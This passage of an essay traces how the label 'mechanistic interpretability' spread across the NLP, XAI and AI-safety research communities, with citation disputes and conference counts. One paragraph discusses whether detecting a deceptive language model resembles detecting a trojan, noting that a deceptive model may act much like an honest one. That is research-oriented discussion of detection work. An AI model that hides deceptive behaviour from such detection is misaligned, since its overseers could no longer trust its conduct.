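Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite the guide's decision to class activation patching as mechanistic but not Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method. This example shows that the guide's boundary was unclear, but not that it followed social ties. The guide credited both techniques to the same paper, so social ties can't explain why it classified them differently. The reason may have been technical, since patching is used to find where a model stores a fact, while editing changes the fact.

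The rest of the evidence is mostly complaints. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote social media posts by six researchers who objected that mechanistic work repeated or ignored earlier research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that one post from the mechanistic community failed to acknowledge much of the previous work, and that this was "not atypical". In 2024 Andreas wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

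The organisers of BlackboxNLP tried to bring the groups together in 2023 by inviting mechanistic researchers to a panel on the subject. Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community was engaging more with academic conferences, but not with the NLP venues devoted to interpretability. This is stronger evidence than the complaints, because Nanda had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

These sources establish that there was friction and that several well-placed people thought the label was partly social, but not how often it was applied because of who did the work instead of which methods they used. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side, chose their own examples, and published the paper at BlackboxNLP, the NLP side's workshop. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote one of the six complaints, was an editor of the proceedings. Saphra and Wiegreffe did consult Olah and Nanda, and they acknowledge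 that their "history" depends on events barely two years old.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tell a similar story from within XAI, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their version is not independent confirmation. They add the other side's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. They also think the clash led both groups to re-examine their methods.

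### Casper's charge of renaming

Stephen Casper's argument about superposition and entanglement was part of a broader argument from 2023, in which he accused his own field, the AI safety interpretability community, of reinventing, reframing or renaming several existing lines of research. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on the literature, and had heard them somewhat dismissively call everyone else's work "traditional interpretability".

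To show how narrow the community's interests were, Casper pointed to a 2022 survey of interpretability he co-wrote. Only 1 of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of only 4. These figures show that there was a lot of other research to read, but they are a poor measure of the community's share of the field, because Casper and his co-authors chose how to divide the survey, and some subsections may cover many more papers than others.

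Casper's most original comparison was with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. If we see a network turn 2 into 4 and 3 into 6, and propose that it doubles its input, we have written a program to fit examples of behaviour, as program synthesis does. Working from the network's weights instead is more like translating a program from one language into another. Either way, a researcher has to propose an algorithm before testing whether the network uses it, and Casper thought proposing it was the hard part.

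Casper argued that program synthesis scaled badly to large problems, and that its researchers had explained why in textbooks. In his view, mechanistic researchers had avoided this difficulty by studying tasks for which a person could easily write the program, such as modular addition. He argued that success on these tasks did not show that the approach would work on a large model, and that only automation could make it practical. He recommended building on existing methods for turning networks into decision trees or short programs.

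Language models have since become much better at writing and translating programs, which weakens Casper's reason for expecting the hard part to stay hard. But his point about the literature does not depend on that prediction.

### Replies to Casper

A commenter on Casper's post agreed that mechanistic researchers might benefit from reading about program synthesis, but thought it was "far too strong" to call their work a reinvention of it. Two tasks can have a similar structure without one copying the other. The commenter also objected that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper accepted this in general, but replied that toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with other methods, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction.

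Another reader disputed Casper's claim that detecting a deceptive model was almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that a particular cue triggers. The reader replied that a trojaned model behaves very differently when the cue appears, whereas a deceptive model may behave much like an honest one. Whether we call a model deceptive depends partly on how it reasons. A method that looks for sudden changes in behaviour could therefore find a trojan but miss a deceptive model.

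A third reader defended reinvention itself, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they already know, so describing an old problem in new terms can lead them to ideas they would otherwise have missed. Someone who works out a method from scratch may also understand it better than someone who takes it from a paper. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but said this did not show that it had been in his examples.

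The reply about reframing is a good reason to use new concepts but a weaker reason to leave out citations. A researcher can work out an idea independently, then search for earlier versions and cite them, much as Elhage and colleagues did in their 2022 article on superposition.

Other readers agreed with Casper and added examples. One pointed out that Geiger and colleagues' work on causal abstraction was closely related to causal scrubbing, and said they had seen the same neglect of outside literature in alignment research on learning human values. Another thought that the alignment community had read little on causality beyond a 2008 textbook by Judea Pearl.

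### Boundary-work

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe their work to distinguish it from rival activities. Their authority, funding and independence may depend on where the boundary lies. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose the one that suited the contrast.

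Olah's account of coining "mechanistic" describes boundary-work in this sense, because he wanted to separate one kind of research from another that had a bad reputation. The two kinds do differ, since reading a circuit from a network's weights is unlike drawing a saliency map. But when NLP interpretability became the neighbouring field, that contrast no longer marked the boundary, and Nanda's guide relied on culture and taste instead. NLP researchers were defending a boundary too, because publicly stating that a result is "not new" is a claim about who deserves credit for it.

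The opposing view is that a good technical definition can distinguish the field without referring to researchers' backgrounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose one such definition, while Kästner and Crook argue that the field differs in how researchers coordinate their methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". They intend this definition to connect the field with other research on networks' internals while keeping its focus on computation.

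Some of these definitions would exclude plain probes by alignment researchers and include causal experiments by NLP researchers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability includes the 2020 papers by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, neither of which came from the mechanistic community.

Much of this disagreement arises because Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend how researchers should use the word, while Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how researchers do use it. Both can be right, because a word can have a precise definition that researchers ignore.

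### Counts by conference

Researchers could test this description with data, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing so in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They searched the abstracts of three large machine-learning conferences for "explainable", "interpretable" and related words, then used a language model to pick out 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models. The language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it claimed to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

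Mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of 19% of the papers, slightly more than the 18% for saliency maps and other input attribution methods. Concept-based explanations, which included sparse autoencoders, were the largest group at 31%. A paper could belong to more than one group. As a check, the researchers also examined two 2025 conferences, CVPR in computer vision and ACL in NLP.

| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Input attribution and saliency |
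|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18% | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23% | 11% |
| ICML 2023 | 8% | 24% |
| ICML 2024 | 17% | 25% |
| ICLR 2024 | 20% | 15% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30% | 15% |
| CVPR 2025 (vision) | 8% | 23% |
| ACL 2025 (NLP) | 27% | 9% |

The mechanistic share rose from one year to the next at all three machine-learning conferences. In 2025 it was much higher at the NLP conference than at the vision conference, although the term was invented for research on images. The samples from those two conferences were small, with at most 108 and 79 papers.

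The ACL figure is hard to reconcile with the view that "mechanistic" still names only a community outside NLP. It fits the broad cultural sense better. NLP researchers may have started to call their work mechanistic, or mechanistic researchers may have started to submit to ACL. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations because they record each paper's stated topic, not who wrote it.

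The search terms may also have missed relevant work. The abstract of a study on which grammatical properties a language model represents may not include "interpretable" or "explainable", even though NLP researchers would consider the study a central example of interpretability.

### What a direct test would need

None of these counts directly tests Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim. A direct test would have to measure method and community separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by whether the lead authors had entered the field through alignment or had close ties to ACL. That is reasonable for a history, but if we use authors' backgrounds to decide which papers are mechanistic, we can't then count the match between label and background as a finding.

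A better test would use a large sample of papers on the insides of language models. Judges would read descriptions of the methods, with the authors' names, the conference and the word "mechanistic" removed, and record whether each study used a probe, an intervention, a circuit and so on. Other researchers would work out each author's community from their earlier co-authors and training programmes. The test would then compare papers that use the same method, to see whether community still predicts which ones use the word "mechanistic".

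Suppose the sample contains 200 papers that use activation patching, 100 by alignment researchers and 100 by NLP researchers. If 80 of the alignment papers and 78 of the NLP papers use the label "mechanistic", the label depends on the method. If the numbers are 80 and 30, it also depends on the community. Anyone running this comparison would have to repeat it for each year, because Saphra and Wiegreffe's account implies that the gap was wide around 2022 and then began to close.

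The complaint about missing citations needs a separate test with a baseline. If NLP researchers wrote 60% of the relevant earlier papers on probing but only 15% of those that mechanistic researchers cite, NLP work receives a quarter of the citations we would expect. But researchers in every field cite their own colleagues more than outsiders, and the charge is that mechanistic researchers do so to an unusual degree. Testing that charge would also require knowing how often NLP researchers cite relevant work from computer vision or neuroscience.

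### Why NLP researchers took up the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the spread of the label mainly to incentives. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability: when Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD in 2024 which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named it. Professors need students, and a professor who had studied the insides of language models for years could attract them by using the new name.

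Mechanistic interpretability had also received millions of dollars in grants from charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI alignment. Student societies at elite universities offered free meals at discussions of the field and the dangers of AI.

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLP researchers adopted the label to signal that they were engaging with mechanistic work. In 2024 Nanda was pleased to see the label spreading among people who did not identify with effective altruism.

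Saphra and Wiegreffe offer little direct evidence of why researchers changed labels. They did not survey them, and some may have thought that "mechanistic" described their work. An NLP researcher who had been intervening on neurons since 2019 had a better technical claim to the word than many people who already used it.

The incentives could also reverse if the alignment community loses interest in mechanistic interpretability and takes some of its resources elsewhere, as Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that it might. The name has so far stayed in use, even though Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering in 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented that decision as a change of direction for a team that still does interpretability research.

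### Explainable AI and the mechanistic community

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is mostly about NLP, and explainable AI appears in it mainly as the source of saliency maps, so someone from explainable AI could feel left out by both sides.

A reader made that complaint in a November 2025 comment on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025). Sharkey had argued that mechanistic interpretability already had a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions and standards, inherited from computational neuroscience and early neural network research. The reader asked why this account left out almost all research on explainable and interpretable machine learning. The reader also found it odd that Olah had coined "mechanistic" to distance the work from methods with known weaknesses, when mechanistic methods kept running into the same weaknesses.

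A single comment can't show how common the neglect is, but it does point to a real difference in how the two groups treat each other's work. Writers from XAI routinely count mechanistic interpretability as part of their field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call it a research programme within XAI, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list it alongside LIME and SHAP as a kind of post-hoc explanation. Histories by mechanistic researchers are more likely to begin with neuroscience or the Circuits thread.

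In the same discussion, Sharkey accepted that others place the field within machine learning and saw no conflict with his own view. He also doubted that knowing more computational neuroscience would have saved mechanistic researchers a huge amount of time, though it might have saved some.

XAI and mechanistic interpretability also differ in who uses their methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had recently used explanation methods in a project. 24 had used input attribution, and only 4 mechanistic interpretability. The sample was small and mostly academic, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Still, readers of recent conference papers may expect mechanistic methods to be much more common in practice than they were in this group.

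### Signs of merger

People from the different communities now organise events and write papers together. Nanda, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva were among the organisers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, in 2024. Geiger and Geva had both published on the inner workings of language models at NLP conferences. Sharkey wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with colleagues including Nanda, Martin Wattenberg, who co-invented the XAI method TCAV, and Casper, who had accused the mechanistic interpretability community of insularity two years earlier.

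They also share tests and tools. Belinkov and Wiegreffe co-wrote MIB, the benchmark for mechanistic interpretability by Mueller and colleagues. The library for making Anthropic's attribution graphs appeared at BlackboxNLP. In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because this simple, boring technique works. NLP researchers had been using probes for about nine years by then.

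The clearest sign is a survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026. Barez helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop, and the co-authors include Saphra, Geva and Yanai Elazar, the lead author of *Amnesic Probing*. They write that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". They also count work from long before the term existed, including Hinton's in 1986, as part of the field's history. A figure in the survey colours formally published work orange and other research outputs green, so that readers used to peer review can tell them apart.

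The communities have therefore merged under the newer group's name. This survey includes the older work, but readers who learn the history from it may not realise that many of the researchers who did that work called it something else, or that some objected to the newer name.

NLP and mechanistic researchers still differ in some of their interests. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that NLP researchers were more likely to use ideas from linguistics and automata theory, while mechanistic researchers were more likely to study circuits and take up Anthropic's most recent work. They also noted that mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences, or new workshops of their own, to the NLP venues that covered the same topics.

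### Costs for someone entering the field

To find the relevant literature, a researcher from XAI or NLP has to guess which terms other people used. A search for "activation patching" may miss the 2020 papers on causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions, and a search for "superposition" may miss decades of work on distributed representations.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability" to count publications, but the phrase alone returned many papers about biological mechanisms, especially in the medical database PubMed. One used machine learning to study a kind of brain tumour. When they added "neural networks" to the search, they lost papers whose authors did not use the mechanistic label. For 2024, the Web of Science listed about 85 times as many publications under "explainable artificial intelligence" as under "mechanistic interpretability".

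Introductory guides can make the gap worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A student who relies on one of them may not cite a method's inventors or know the objections to it, such as the 2018 and 2019 control experiments on probes. Conversely, an XAI researcher who reads only about saliency maps and SHAP may not know that interventions can test whether a model uses the information that a method highlights.

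The divide probably affects peer review too, although the evidence is indirect. A mechanistic paper submitted to an NLP conference may get a reviewer who knows the probing literature and asks for baselines that the authors have never heard of. If the authors avoid NLP conferences, as many mechanistic researchers have, their reviewers may not notice that the baselines are missing. An NLP researcher who submits a careful probing study to a mechanistic workshop could get a reviewer who expects a circuit. An XAI researcher might be asked for a causal experiment when the explanation was meant to help a doctor.

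Newcomers can reduce these problems by searching for an operation under several names. Someone who wants to copy an activation from one run into another can search for "patching", "interchange" and "mediation", then look through the papers that the results cite and the papers that cite them. Asking someone in each community for comments before submitting a paper also helps. Both steps take time, and the people who most need them are the least likely to know that the other literature exists.
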